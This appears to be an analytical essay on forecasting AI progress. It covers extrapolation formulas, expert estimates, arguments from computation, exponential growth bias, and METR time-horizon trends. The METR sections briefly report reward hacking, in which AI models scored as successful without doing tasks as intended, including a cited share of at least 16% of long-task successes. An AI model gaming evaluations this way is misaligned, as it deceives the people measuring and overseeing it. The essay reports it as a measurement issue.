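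Whether each step takes more effort than the last can depend on how the steps are measured. An OECD essay illustrates this with American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, research effort stayed roughly constant and yields rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year, from about 100 to about 150. The research needed for each additional bushel per acre therefore stayed roughly constant, but annual growth fell from 1.5% to 1.0%, so each percentage point of growth required more research than the last.

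The unit also changes the forecast. Going from 150 bushels to 300 takes 100 years at 1.5 bushels a year, but about 70 at a steady 1% a year. Bushels are the better unit here because the record is steady in bushels but not in percentages.

Asterisk itself objects that growth may have become harder to achieve even though ideas haven't become harder to find. It relies on a 2025 paper by Teresa Fort and colleagues, who compared American firms' patents with their research spending. The average firm's ratio of patents to spending has risen by 50% since 1977, though the data vary so much that there may have been no real change. Firms also produce three times as many "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones, per research dollar. Asterisk concludes that markets have become worse at rewarding firms with good ideas.

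This is a reasonable explanation of slow productivity growth across an economy, which depends partly on which firms gain market share. It's less convincing for chip density, a technical measure that doesn't depend on market share in the same way. The two findings can both be true. If each doubling of density requires more inventions than the last, the cost of a doubling will rise even when the cost of an invention stays the same. Forecasters who count inventions would then need a different formula from those who count doublings, even in the same industry.

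Crowding has a different effect from rising costs. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, Hanson writes that where people have measured it, the rate of progress looks closer to the square root of the number of researchers. If so, a workforce that doubles every five years doubles the rate of progress every ten, and the growing-rate formula still applies with D set to ten instead of five.

Hanson was answering the suggestion that *ems*, computer emulations of human brains, could finish AI research almost immediately. In the version he quotes, vast numbers of fast, talented ems speed up progress a hundred billion times, which cuts three centuries of work to a tenth of a second. Taking the square root of that speedup would only lengthen the work to about eight hours, so his case depends mostly on his other objections, such as the enormous cost of running so many fast ems and the fact that most innovation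 doesn't come from formal research.

### Five percent in twenty years

In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), Hanson guessed that AI had come 5–10% of the way to human-level ability in 20 years, at least in the areas he knew best. If the figure is 5%, linear extrapolation leaves 380 years. If the rate of progress has been doubling every ten years and continues to, about 39 years are left.

The formula requires the remaining distance in years at today's rate, not at the average rate so far. Over the whole 20 years, the field averaged 0.25 percentage points a year, and at that rate the remaining 95 points would take 380 years. But if the rate doubled every ten years, the field did a third of its work in the first decade and two-thirds in the second, and by the end it was moving at 0.46 points a year. At that rate, the remaining points would take 206 years, which the formula converts into 39. Entering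 380 instead gives 48 years, which is too long.

One equation does both steps. If a field has covered a fraction f of the distance in the past t years, then

T = D × log₂(1 + ((1 − f) / f) × (1 − 2^(−t/D)))

The table applies it to 5% in 20 years.

| Rate doubles every | Today's rate (points a year) | Distance at today's rate | Years left | Years left using the average rate by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
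| Never | 0.25 | 380 | 380 | 380 |
| 40 years | 0.30 | 321 | 109 | 117 |
| 20 years | 0.35 | 274 | 68 | 76 |
| 10 years | 0.46 | 206 | 39 | 48 |
| 5 years | 0.74 | 128 | 21 | 29 |

Even if the rate of progress takes 40 years to double, the wait falls by more than two-thirds. The expert's exact percentage also matters much less. If the rate doubles every decade, the gap between answers of 5% and 10% shrinks from 200 years to about ten.

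The experts' accounts don't clearly support any of these doubling times. Hanson noticed no acceleration in his area, and neither did Melanie Mitchell in analogical reasoning or Murray Shanahan in knowledge representation. Francesca Rossi reported a slowdown in constraint reasoning. Kautz, who put language at 10%, told Hanson in 2016 that progress had noticeably accelerated in the last five years. If the rate doubled once at the start of those five years, it went from 0.4 points a year to 0.8. With no further acceleration, the remaining 90 points would take about 112 years at the newer rate, compared with 180 at the average rate.

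Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, pointed out that such answers conflict with experts' direct forecasts. When asked for a date, experts apparently expected human-level AI in 30 or 40 years, yet most subfields had apparently covered only 5% or 10% of the distance in 20 years. Grace suggested that the small sample might have happened to consist of slow subfields or researchers who were hard to impress.

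Acceleration could reconcile the two. If the rate of progress doubles every nine years, a field that covered 5% of the distance in 20 years would need about 36 more to cover the rest. But the rate would have risen nearly fivefold during those 20 years, and people who worked in the field throughout should have noticed. Either most of the acceleration was still to come, or the percentages were a poor measure of the distance.

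### The argument from computation

Xu and Shulman argue that the percentages are the problem. Linear extrapolation assumes that the conditions behind past progress will continue, and those conditions included enormous growth in computation. Hanson's survey implies a median wait of another 372 years, and Xu and Shulman work out what such growth would involve over that period.

Over 372 years, world output growing at 3.5% a year would let people spend about 10⁵ times as much on the largest training run. The price of computation had been falling tenfold every 7.7 years, and at that rate the same money would buy 10⁴⁸ times as much computation by the end of the period. Together these multiply the available computation by about 10⁵³. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, so the largest run at the end of the period would use about 10⁷⁶.

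Xu and Shulman call 10⁷⁶ operations vast compared with the computation involved in the evolution of human intelligence. It also exceeds anything physically plausible on Earth. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, and at room temperature all the sunlight that has ever reached Earth would power only about 10⁵⁵ erasures. If human intelligence evolved with far less computation, human-level AI presumably doesn't need 10⁷⁶ operations. Xu and Shulman conclude that experts' percentages would climb faster as inputs grew, with the last few factors of ten adding much more than the early ones.

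A comparison between humans and chimpanzees suggests that a large gap in ability can close in a small share of the total time. Human brains have less than ten times as much tissue as chimpanzee brains, but the difference in mental ability is huge. Chimpanzees appeared after more than 99% of evolution's timespan, yet experts would probably rate a "chimpanzee AI" as much less than 90% of the way to human level.

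One reply is that the bottleneck may be ideas rather than computation. Perhaps nobody would know how to build human-level AI even with unlimited computers, and the 372 years are how long people need to work out how. The 10⁷⁶ operations would then be available but not necessary. This is fair, because the extrapolation only implies that the computation will exist.

The reply becomes hard to defend at such quantities of computation. Evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything, and someone with vastly more computation than evolution used could search just as blindly. A critic can answer that evolution may have been extraordinarily lucky, since observers exist only on planets where intelligence evolved. Xu and Shulman doubt that intelligence was much harder to evolve than it appears, given when the relevant steps happened and how often separate lineages evolved similar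 abilities.

Prices also can't fall by a factor of 10⁴⁸, as Xu and Shulman recognise. If computation drives progress and its growth slows, progress could slow too, and the wait could be longer than a linear forecast suggests. So the argument depends on evidence from evolution that the requirement is modest. The growth of computation alone would show only that past conditions can't continue for 372 years.

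Another reply is that Hanson himself measures progress in doublings of the world economy rather than calendar years. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, he treats three centuries as 20 doublings, at one every 15 years. If ems arrived after ten doublings, the other ten would take only ten months in an economy that doubled every month. Hanson therefore accepts that growing inputs can shorten the wait dramatically. Twenty doublings make the economy about a million times larger, which seems far less absurd than 10⁵³.

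This makes Hanson's forecast consistent, but the problem remains. Most of the 10⁵³ comes from cheaper computation, and Hanson agrees that hardware partly drives AI progress. He expects hardware to improve more slowly than in the past, so his 20 doublings would bring less computation than the trend implies. Unless the slowdown is severe, they would still bring far more than evolution seems to have needed. In a later interview with The Blaze, *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, Hanson said AGI probably wouldn't arrive until 2150. That is decades earlier than the date linear extrapolation gives from even a 10% answer in 2012.

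The argument also depends on which survey result one extrapolates. For the 142 years implied by the most experienced people in the 2016 survey, Xu and Shulman get about 10⁴³ operations, which they call "more arguable but still extremely high". For the 36 years implied by the whole sample, the same trends in output and prices multiply computation by only about 10⁵. At fivefold growth a year, the field achieves that increase in seven and a half years, so the requirement is not absurd.

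Xu and Shulman object to the shorter forecasts for a different reason. Computation for the largest models had recently been growing tenfold a year, and no one could sustain that for 30 years. But this doesn't show whether 36 years is too long or too short. AI Impacts reports that when respondents to that survey were asked directly, their median answer was 40 years from 2016, or 2056, the same year the linear extrapolation gives. The argument from computation is strong against a wait of several centuries but weak against one of several decades.

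### Choosing a formula

The dates of past steps are the best guide to whether progress is accelerating. A forecaster can split the record in half and count the equal-sized steps in each half. If the rate doubles every ten years, the second half of a 20-year record contains two-thirds of the steps. If it doubles every 20 years, the second half contains 59%. In a record of 12 steps, that's about seven in the second half, compared with six at a constant rate, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A forecaster can therefore detect fast acceleration in a short record, but can't rule out slower acceleration that would still cut centuries from a long forecast.

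When the pace has been steady, the forecaster should check how research effort changed. American corn research was roughly constant, so there is no sign that each additional bushel required more research than the last, and more researchers might have sped up progress. Chip density kept the same doubling time only because the number of researchers grew 18-fold. T = N × D would have dated the next chip milestones correctly throughout, but anyone using it was assuming that research effort would keep growing. Most forecasts that extrapolate a capability's doubling time rely on the same assumption.

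Lists of breakthroughs rarely contain enough dated items for either check, but the forecaster can still calculate the date under each formula and see how much the choice matters. Besiroglu's three unlocks take nine years at a constant pace, about six if the pace doubles every five years, and 13 if each needs a thousand times more computation. That seven-year spread is wide but usable, whereas for "5% in 20 years" the estimates range from 21 to 380 years.

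Finally, the forecaster should work out what inputs the date requires, as Xu and Shulman did. Besiroglu's unlocks would require computation to grow fivefold every year for 13 years, but at that pace even the ten-thousandfold increase he thought possible would be complete in less than six. The arithmetic behind the 13-year answer is sound, but it assumes growth that Besiroglu doubted would continue.

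## Why intuition misjudges the distance, and what helps

Many people find the results of these formulas hard to believe. For example, when the first 5% of a distance took 20 years, the last 95% can take 39. One reason is that the share of the distance covered is a poor guide to the time left unless one also knows how fast progress is growing.

### How close a milestone looks

Suppose a field's accumulated progress, meaning the total distance it has covered so far, doubles every D years. When the milestone is T years away, the field has covered a fraction f = 2^(−T/D) of the distance. Solving for the time left gives

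T = D × log₂(1/f)

Five years before the end, a field whose accumulated progress doubles every year has covered only about 3% of the distance, because the remaining five doublings will multiply its progress by 32. A field whose progress doubles every five years has covered half. Both are five years from the end, but the first looks far from it and the second looks close.

| Share covered | Doublings left | Years left, doubling every year | Every 2 years | Every 5 years | Every 10 years |
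|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.6 | 6.6 | 13 | 33 | 66 |
| 3% | 5.1 | 5.1 | 10 | 25 | 51 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 17 | 33 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

Ranking technologies by how far they have come can therefore put them in the wrong order. One that is 10% of the way and doubles every year will arrive before one that is halfway and doubles every five years. Fast growth also leaves less time to react. If people start paying attention to a technology when it is 10% of the way, they have about 17 years to prepare if it doubles every five years, but just over three if it doubles every year.

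This formula assumes that growth has lasted for many doubling times. For a shorter record, the longer equation in the previous section is more accurate. For example, if the first 5% took 20 years and the rate doubles every decade, the short formula gives 43 more years instead of 39.

Kurzweil has used the Human Genome Project to make the same point. The project began in 1990 with a plan to finish in 15 years. In his telling, critics thought it was failing when it had sequenced only 1% of the genome after about seven years. He says it was on schedule, because its output was doubling every year and 1% is only 6.6 doublings from 100%. The project finished early, in 2003.

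The actual path was less regular than a doubling every year. Scientists announced a working draft in 2000 that covered most of the genome. Starting from Kurzweil's 1% in 1997, that is about six doublings in three years. The project then spent another three years filling gaps and correcting errors. Much of its early effort had also gone into mapping the genome and improving methods, which a count of sequenced DNA leaves out. The example shows that 1% was compatible with finishing on time, but not that anyone could have worked out the finishing date from the 1% alone.

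### Guessing how much

*Exponential growth bias* is psychologists' term for the tendency to underestimate exponential growth by treating it as closer to linear than it is. *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* (Teichman and Zamir, 2022) describes the evidence for it as wide and robust, with experiments and observational studies in many contexts and populations.

Much of this research goes back to a 1975 study by Wagenaar and Sagaria, who showed people the start of a growing series, as numbers or as a graph, and asked them to extend it. Timmers and Wagenaar continued the work in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977). In their example, an index rises from 3 in 1971 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 over the next four years. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so the best prediction for 1980 is 22,026. Someone who kept adding the last yearly increase, 93, would predict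 613.

Wagenaar and Sagaria summarised people's guesses in a formula, which Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, restate:

guess = α × κ × (1 + ρ)^(βt)

Here κ is the starting value, ρ is the growth rate and t is the elapsed time. The number β, between 0 and 1, slows the growth a person perceives, while α, which is at least 1, partly compensates by raising the starting point. Both equal 1 for someone who guesses accurately. Someone with β at 0.5 and α at 1 treats ten doublings as five, and so expects a 32-fold increase instead of a 1,024-fold one. If the formula also described how people judge dates, the same person would expect any given increase to take twice as long as it does.

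Critics have since questioned the design of the 1975 experiment. One problem with such tasks is that a few numbers don't determine how a series continues. A fourth-order polynomial, which uses powers of time up to the fourth, passes exactly through 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 but reaches only about 4,400 in 1980. A participant who gave that answer would have missed the "correct" value by a factor of five, despite fitting the data.

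Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, tested a proposal by a researcher named Jones that people fit the simplest polynomial to the points they see. They presented the same curve with three, five or seven points. With three points, the simplest polynomial reaches only about 950 in 1980, so if Jones was right, more points should lead to higher predictions. The extra points did not improve the extrapolations, which counts against his explanation. The result doesn't remove the ambiguity, because participants could also have expected the growth to slow down, which was consistent with the numbers they saw.

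Later experiments avoid the problem by stating the growth rate. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) reports one conducted in March 2020, when Swiss schools and universities were closed because of COVID-19. The participants, 459 non-STEM students at Swiss universities, read about a country with 974 infections and answered by intuition, without a calculator. One group was told that infections grow by 26% a day and estimated the total after 30 days. The correct answer is about a million, but the median answer was 15,000, and 90% of the group guessed too low.

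The median student, who answered 15,000, allowed for some compounding, but not much. Adding the same number of infections every day would give about 8,600. At 26% growth a day, infections double ten times in thirty days, but reaching 15,000 takes only about four doublings.

People also misjudge growth that has already happened. For *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked Americans in mid-March 2020 to guess the total number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. The average guesses formed nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth over the period by 45.7%. Some of this error may come from not knowing the figures, since people who have to guess five numbers tend to space them evenly. A forecaster who estimates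 a field's current pace from memory could still make the same mistake and start from too low a rate.

### Guessing when

In these experiments, people mostly estimate an amount at a given date. A technology forecaster needs the reverse, the date at which progress reaches a given level. People are much better at estimating that date when they know the growth rate.

Schonger and Sele asked other randomly chosen groups how long the country would take to reach a million infections. They gave some students the daily growth percentage and others the equivalent doubling time. In the table, the figure in brackets is the share of students who underestimated the growth, by naming too few infections or too many days.

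| Question | Correct answer | Median, told the growth rate | Median, told the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections after 30 days, fast growth | about 1 million | 15,000 (90%) | 256,000 (67%) |
| Infections after 30 days, slow growth | about 13,000 | 5,000 (65%) | 15,000 (41%) |
| Days to 1 million, fast growth | 30 | 30 (42%) | 30 (21%) |
| Days to 1 million, slow growth | 80 | 90 (54%) | 80 (28%) |

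"Fast" means growth of 26% a day, or a doubling every three days, and "slow" means 9% a day, or a doubling every eight. Random errors would put up to half the students on the wrong side of the correct answer, so shares of 21% or 42% are not evidence of a general bias.

The answers to the two questions differ by more than arithmetic alone would produce. Someone who perceives four doublings in 30 days, as the median answer of 15,000 implies, should expect ten doublings to take about 76 days. Someone who assumes linear growth should expect nearly 11 years. The median student asked for a date said 30 days, so the students asked for dates were presumably reasoning differently. Those who knew the doubling time was three days could have multiplied it by the roughly ten doublings between 974 and a million. The result is less impressive for the others, because "a month" is also a natural guess for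 someone who has no idea.

The students also judged the effect of a slowdown well when the question was about time. Cutting growth from the fast rate to the slow one delays the millionth infection by about 50 days. The median estimate was 60 days among students who knew the growth rates and 50 among those who knew the doubling times. Other students estimated how many infections the same slowdown would prevent within 30 days. The correct answer is about 985,000, but the median estimate was 8,600 among those who knew the growth rates and 82,000 among those who knew the doubling times.

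An older experiment by Wagenaar and Timmers suggests the opposite. They had people watch a pond fill with duckweed and predict how much longer the plant would take to cover it. Zhang, McDougle and Leonard cite it in *Thinking about doing* among studies in which people treat exponential growth as closer to linear. A classroom puzzle in *Mathematical modelling of exponential growth as a rich learning environment for mathematics classrooms* shows how large the error can be. Algae double in area every day and cover a whole pond after 60 days, so they cover half of it on day 59. On day 55 they cover about 3%, and an observer who extrapolated linearly from the start would expect to wait another 1,705 days instead of five.

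The most likely explanation for the conflict is that the Swiss students knew the growth rate, while the people watching the pond had to work it out from what they saw. Technology forecasters usually have to work it out too. The Swiss result is therefore encouraging about their ability to convert a known doubling time into a date, but not about their ability to notice how fast something is growing.

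### What reduces the error

Knowing about the bias doesn't seem to prevent it. After the Swiss students estimated infections, 83% of those who knew the growth rate and 91% of those who knew the doubling time said most other participants had guessed too low. Yet most of these students had guessed too low themselves. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Cordes, Foltice and Langer) found that people strongly overestimate the accuracy of their intuitive answers about exponential growth, even when paid for performance.

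Changing the question works better. In the Swiss experiment, asking for a date and describing growth as a doubling time each helped, and combining them produced the fewest biased answers. A forecaster with a yearly growth rate can convert it to a doubling time, then ask how long a given number of doublings will take.

Presenting the series as a decline also helps. Timmers and Wagenaar gave people falling series, such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, where the best prediction five years later is 3. This is the rising index in reverse, shrinking by the same factor each year. People were considerably more accurate with falling series, in both numbers and graphs, although only about a quarter of those who saw numbers gave statistically correct answers.

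One possible reason is that linear extrapolation fails visibly when a series is falling. The index fell by 694 in the last year, so another fall of that size would make it negative, and anyone who tries it has to reconsider. When a series is rising, a linear guess can be too low without giving an absurd result. Forecasters can often turn a rising series into a falling one, for example by tracking the price of a computation instead of the number of computations a dollar buys.

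Another correction is to calculate one interval at a time. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth* tested this on Americans predicting the next 15 days of the pandemic. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* describes the help they received as extra arithmetical steps on the way to the final number. People who received this kind of help were less biased and supported social distancing more than the control group did.

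*Exponential Growth Bias in the Prediction of COVID-19 Spread and Economic Expectation* (2020) compared four corrections in a randomised experiment on predicting COVID-19 cases. Some participants made their prediction in several short steps. Two other groups learned how wrong their earlier predictions had been, one from numbers and the other from graphs. A fourth group saw a range of forecasts from a statistical model. Predicting in steps reduced the bias compared with no help, but both kinds of feedback and the statistical forecasts reduced it more.

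Forecasters can easily copy the step-by-step method. A quantity that grows fivefold each year reaches 5, 25, 125 and then 625 times its starting size over four years, and writing these numbers down makes it harder to settle on something like 20. Feedback is harder to get, because someone who predicts an event in 2040 can't learn from the result for years. Predicting a measured quantity for each year until then gives some feedback early enough to be useful.

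On a logarithmic scale, steady exponential growth becomes a straight line, which people extend fairly accurately. Hutzler and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, showed 122 people 20 graphs each. Participants underestimated growth most when the graph had a linear scale and showed a later stage of an epidemic. However, people make more mistakes when they describe what a logarithmic graph shows, so a forecaster might use one to extend a trend and then give the result in ordinary units.

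A calculator helps less than people expect. Cordes and colleagues distinguish arithmetical problems, which a calculator can fix, from conceptual ones, such as misunderstanding exponential growth. Their participants were often willing to pay far more for a calculator than it was worth to them. A forecaster with a calculator can also still enter the average past rate instead of the current one.

### When a low guess is reasonable

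Outside the laboratory, expecting less than pure exponential growth is often correct. Schonger and Sele point out in a footnote to their 2021 paper that most or all of the processes people call exponential, from epidemics to the spread of new technologies, run into a limit. They suggest that logistic models may describe the long run better. An S-shaped logistic curve starts almost exponentially, then slows as it approaches a ceiling.

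How much this matters depends on how close the milestone is to the ceiling. For a capability that follows a logistic curve and is now at 1% of its ceiling, the table compares the wait with the wait under pure exponential growth at the same initial rate.

| Milestone, as a share of the ceiling | Doubling times needed, exponential | Doubling times needed, logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 | 3.5 |
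| 50% | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| 90% | 6.5 | 9.8 |
| Above 100% | 6.6 or more | never |

A forecaster can mostly ignore the slowdown when a milestone is well below the ceiling. The slowdown adds years to the wait for a milestone near the ceiling, and a milestone above the ceiling is never reached, so the exponential forecast is wrong. Early data rarely show where the ceiling is, because exponential growth and growth that levels off look almost the same at first.

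In an online discussion titled *all exponentials are eventually s curves*, the poster complained of seeing exponential models every week presented with no mention that growth will end. A commenter agreed that it will, but answered that people who use this fact to make predictions tend to be just as wrong as those who ignore it. The commenter has a point, because knowing that growth will level off changes a forecast only if the forecaster can say roughly when it will happen and why it would happen then.

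People seem to have good intuitions about some processes that level off. Zhang and colleagues had 50 people play a new game, tossing virtual lollipops at a target, and asked another 50 to predict how a beginner's tosses would improve. The players improved quickly and then slowed down. The researchers could fit a curve of this shape to the answers of 49 predictors, and for 37 of them it fit better than a straight line. But the players levelled off about three times as far from the bullseye as the predictors expected.

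An assumed ceiling on infections is unlikely to explain much of the gap between the Swiss students' guess of 15,000 and the correct answer of a million. Even if the epidemic could infect at most nine million people, roughly the population of Switzerland, logistic growth would still produce about 900,000 infections after 30 days. Some students may have assumed that the country would act to stop the spread, but the question stated the growth rate outright, so the bias in such experiments is probably real. Caution is a more plausible explanation for at least some of the low answers in the older experiments, where people saw a few numbers and had to guess how the series would continue.

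Each question in these experiments had one right answer, and the students knew the growth rate, the starting level and the target. Someone forecasting AI has to estimate all three. The experiments show how people go wrong when they extrapolate growth by intuition, but not how wrong any particular AI forecast is, or even whether it is too early or too late.

They also give no reason to move a calculated date, because the calculation already includes the compounding.

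## Measuring the current rate of progress

Two past measurements are enough for a first estimate of a doubling time. If a quantity grows from h₁ to h₂ in time t, its doubling time is

D = t / log₂(h₂ / h₁)

METR (2026) published a table of 50% time horizons in January 2026, which gives 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. That is 2.4 doublings, or one every 3.7 months. Keeping the same endpoint but starting from OpenAI's o3 (April 2025, 121 minutes) gives a doubling time of 5.2 months, and starting from GPT-5 (August 2025, 214 minutes) gives 6.2 months. Any single model can score a little above or below the trend, and over a few months that difference can affect the result as much as the growth itself, so forecasters fit a line through many models.

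### From test results to a trend line

For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts by hired professionals, who average about five years' experience. For the rest, it uses estimates or times from quality checks. It then runs the AI model six times on each task. Reviewers look through suspicious successes for *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended.

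The curve METR fits to the results is logistic in the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes. One way to write it is

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly P falls as tasks get longer.

Finally, METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line. The slope gives the number of doublings per day, and its inverse is the doubling time. METR also tried linear and hyperbolic fits for models released up to March 2025, but this exponential fit was much better than either.

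METR (2026) explains that the horizon measures how long tasks take people, although it is often misread as how long an AI can work alone. AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, and the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would therefore fix only some of the failures.

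### Which models and which tasks

METR's January table compares its original set of 170 tasks with a new set of 228, called Time Horizon 1.1. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals where METR gives them.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days (162–223) | 196.5 days |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days (129–211) | 130.8 days (107–161) |
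| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days |

"METR's doubling time" could mean anything from three to six and a half months. For instance, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months as the finding of the original plot, although *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* estimated seven months for the period since 2019.

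Measuring over a longer period makes the estimate less sensitive to errors in individual models' measured horizons. Suppose the latest model's true horizon is half the measured one, so the record includes one doubling too many. There have been about 13 doublings since 2019, and removing one lengthens the doubling time calculated from the first and last models by about 9%. Over two years at 89 days per doubling, the same correction lengthens it by 14%, and over one year by about a third. Fitting a line through all the models reduces the effect of these errors, but a short period contains fewer models to fit.

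A long period has the disadvantage of including progress that may have little to do with the current rate. The 196.5-day figure gives weight to GPT-2, a 2019 model that could manage only tasks lasting seconds. If the pace has changed since then, a forecaster who uses the whole record is averaging the old rate with the current one.

One way to choose between the curves is to test which best predicts results that weren't used to fit it. Epoch AI did this in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models. That counts against the 196.5-day figure as a measure of the current pace, though it doesn't establish that 89 days is right. For a forecast a year or two ahead, the period since 2023 seems the most defensible choice, because it leaves out the oldest models but is long enough for METR to give a confidence interval.

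The measured rate also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR switched to a new task set, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth, although the AI models had not changed. The time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. Lower estimates for earlier models and higher ones for later models make the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and it prefers the new set overall.

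Even the software that runs the tests affects the measured horizon somewhat. On the original tasks, o3's horizon was 94 minutes with METR's old testing software and 78 minutes with the new software. On the new tasks, it was 116 minutes with the old software and 119 minutes with the new.

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its *regularisation*, a mathematical penalty that discourages extreme curve fits. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less (METR, 2026). A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so at 131 days per doubling it delays a forecast by six weeks. The 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.0, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026).

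Metavert puts METR's corrected doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days (4.2 months), with an interval of 104 to 158 days. The correction lowered recent horizons more than early ones, which on its own should have lengthened the doubling time, but the newer models METR had added by then presumably offset this. METR's January 2026 note on misreadings reports that horizons grew sixfold over the previous nine months, which is a doubling every three and a half months. About four months is therefore a fair summary of recent estimates, the fastest of which is 89 days.

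### Errors in the level and in the slope

METR's human times are uncertain, but its original method uses only successful human attempts and treats each average time as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with that uncertainty included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons changed more. Taking failed attempts into account raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

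Multiplying every horizon by the same number moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at 131 days per doubling it shifts a forecast by about five months, no matter how distant the milestone is. The effect of an error in the slope, however, grows with every remaining doubling.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the times for those tasks are too short compared with the times for easy ones. Recent models' horizons depend on the harder tasks, so their true horizons would be longer than METR reports, and the true doubling time would be shorter.

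### Why 80% reliability gives a shorter horizon

A model succeeds less often as tasks get longer, so requiring it to succeed more often means choosing shorter tasks. From the formula for the curve, the 80% horizon is

h₈₀ = h / 4^(1/b)

The 4 appears because an 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1. The fivefold gap between the two horizons gives b ≈ 0.86, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about 45%.

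The gap can be much larger for a particular model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that, on the original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. The 50% horizon was a record, while the 80% horizon was about the same as for older models. Someone following the 80% figures would have concluded that this release brought little progress.

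METR says the two trends are very similar over the long run. If so, a forecaster can use the same doubling time for both.

### From 12 hours to a working year

Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026 is a convenient starting point. A working year is 2,000 hours, or about 167 hours a month. Reaching a one-month horizon takes log₂(167/12) = 3.8 doublings, and reaching a one-year horizon takes 7.4. The table gives the resulting dates for each of METR's doubling times.

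| 50% horizon | Doublings from 12 hours | 89 days each | 131 days each | 196.5 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 3.8 | January 2027 | June 2027 | February 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | November 2027 | September 2028 | January 2030 |

The choice of doubling time changes the forecast date by 13 months for the working month and 26 for the working year. With the 131-day doubling time, requiring 80% reliability adds about 2.3 doublings, or ten months, to either forecast, which moves the working month to April 2028.

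These dates are calculated from a trend in test results. They aren't forecasts of when AI will be useful for a month-long or year-long project at a company, where instructions are often vaguer and the staff already know the code.

Both targets are also far above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR calls measurements with Time Horizon 1.1 unreliable.

### What a measurement ceiling does

A test can measure a model's horizon only if it includes tasks that the model fails. Timothy B. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little evidence of its upper limit. METR's confidence interval for the model's horizon is 5 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, a forecast that starts from 66 hours reaches one month at the end of July 2026, and one that starts from 5 hours reaches it at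 the end of November 2027.

A simplified example shows why the interval is so wide. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more. Suppose they all took 16 hours and the curve had its usual steepness (b = 0.86). A model that solved 25 of them would have a horizon of about 84 hours, and one that solved 28 would have a horizon of about 214 hours. The three extra tasks would add 1.3 doublings to the horizon, or nearly six months of progress at 131 days per doubling.

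Reward hacking can have an even larger effect. Metavert cites a METR finding that reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate on tasks longer than eight hours. Removing that share of successes from the model that solved 28 tasks would lower its horizon from 214 hours to about 60. At the ceiling, the estimate depends heavily on how strictly the reviewers define cheating.

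The trend can also be distorted when every new model solves nearly all the tasks, because their measured horizons can bunch together and look like a slowdown even while the models keep improving. A lucky result on a few long tasks can look like a sudden acceleration. Missing models can distort the trend too. METR's tracker had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and METR warns against treating it as a complete list of the most capable models.

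Adding longer tasks narrows the interval somewhat. The top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the central estimate with the original tasks and 2.3 times with Time Horizon 1.1, which has about twice as many long tasks. But timing people on long tasks is expensive. Having three people attempt one 167-hour task would take three months of paid work in total. As of January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks and used estimates for the rest.

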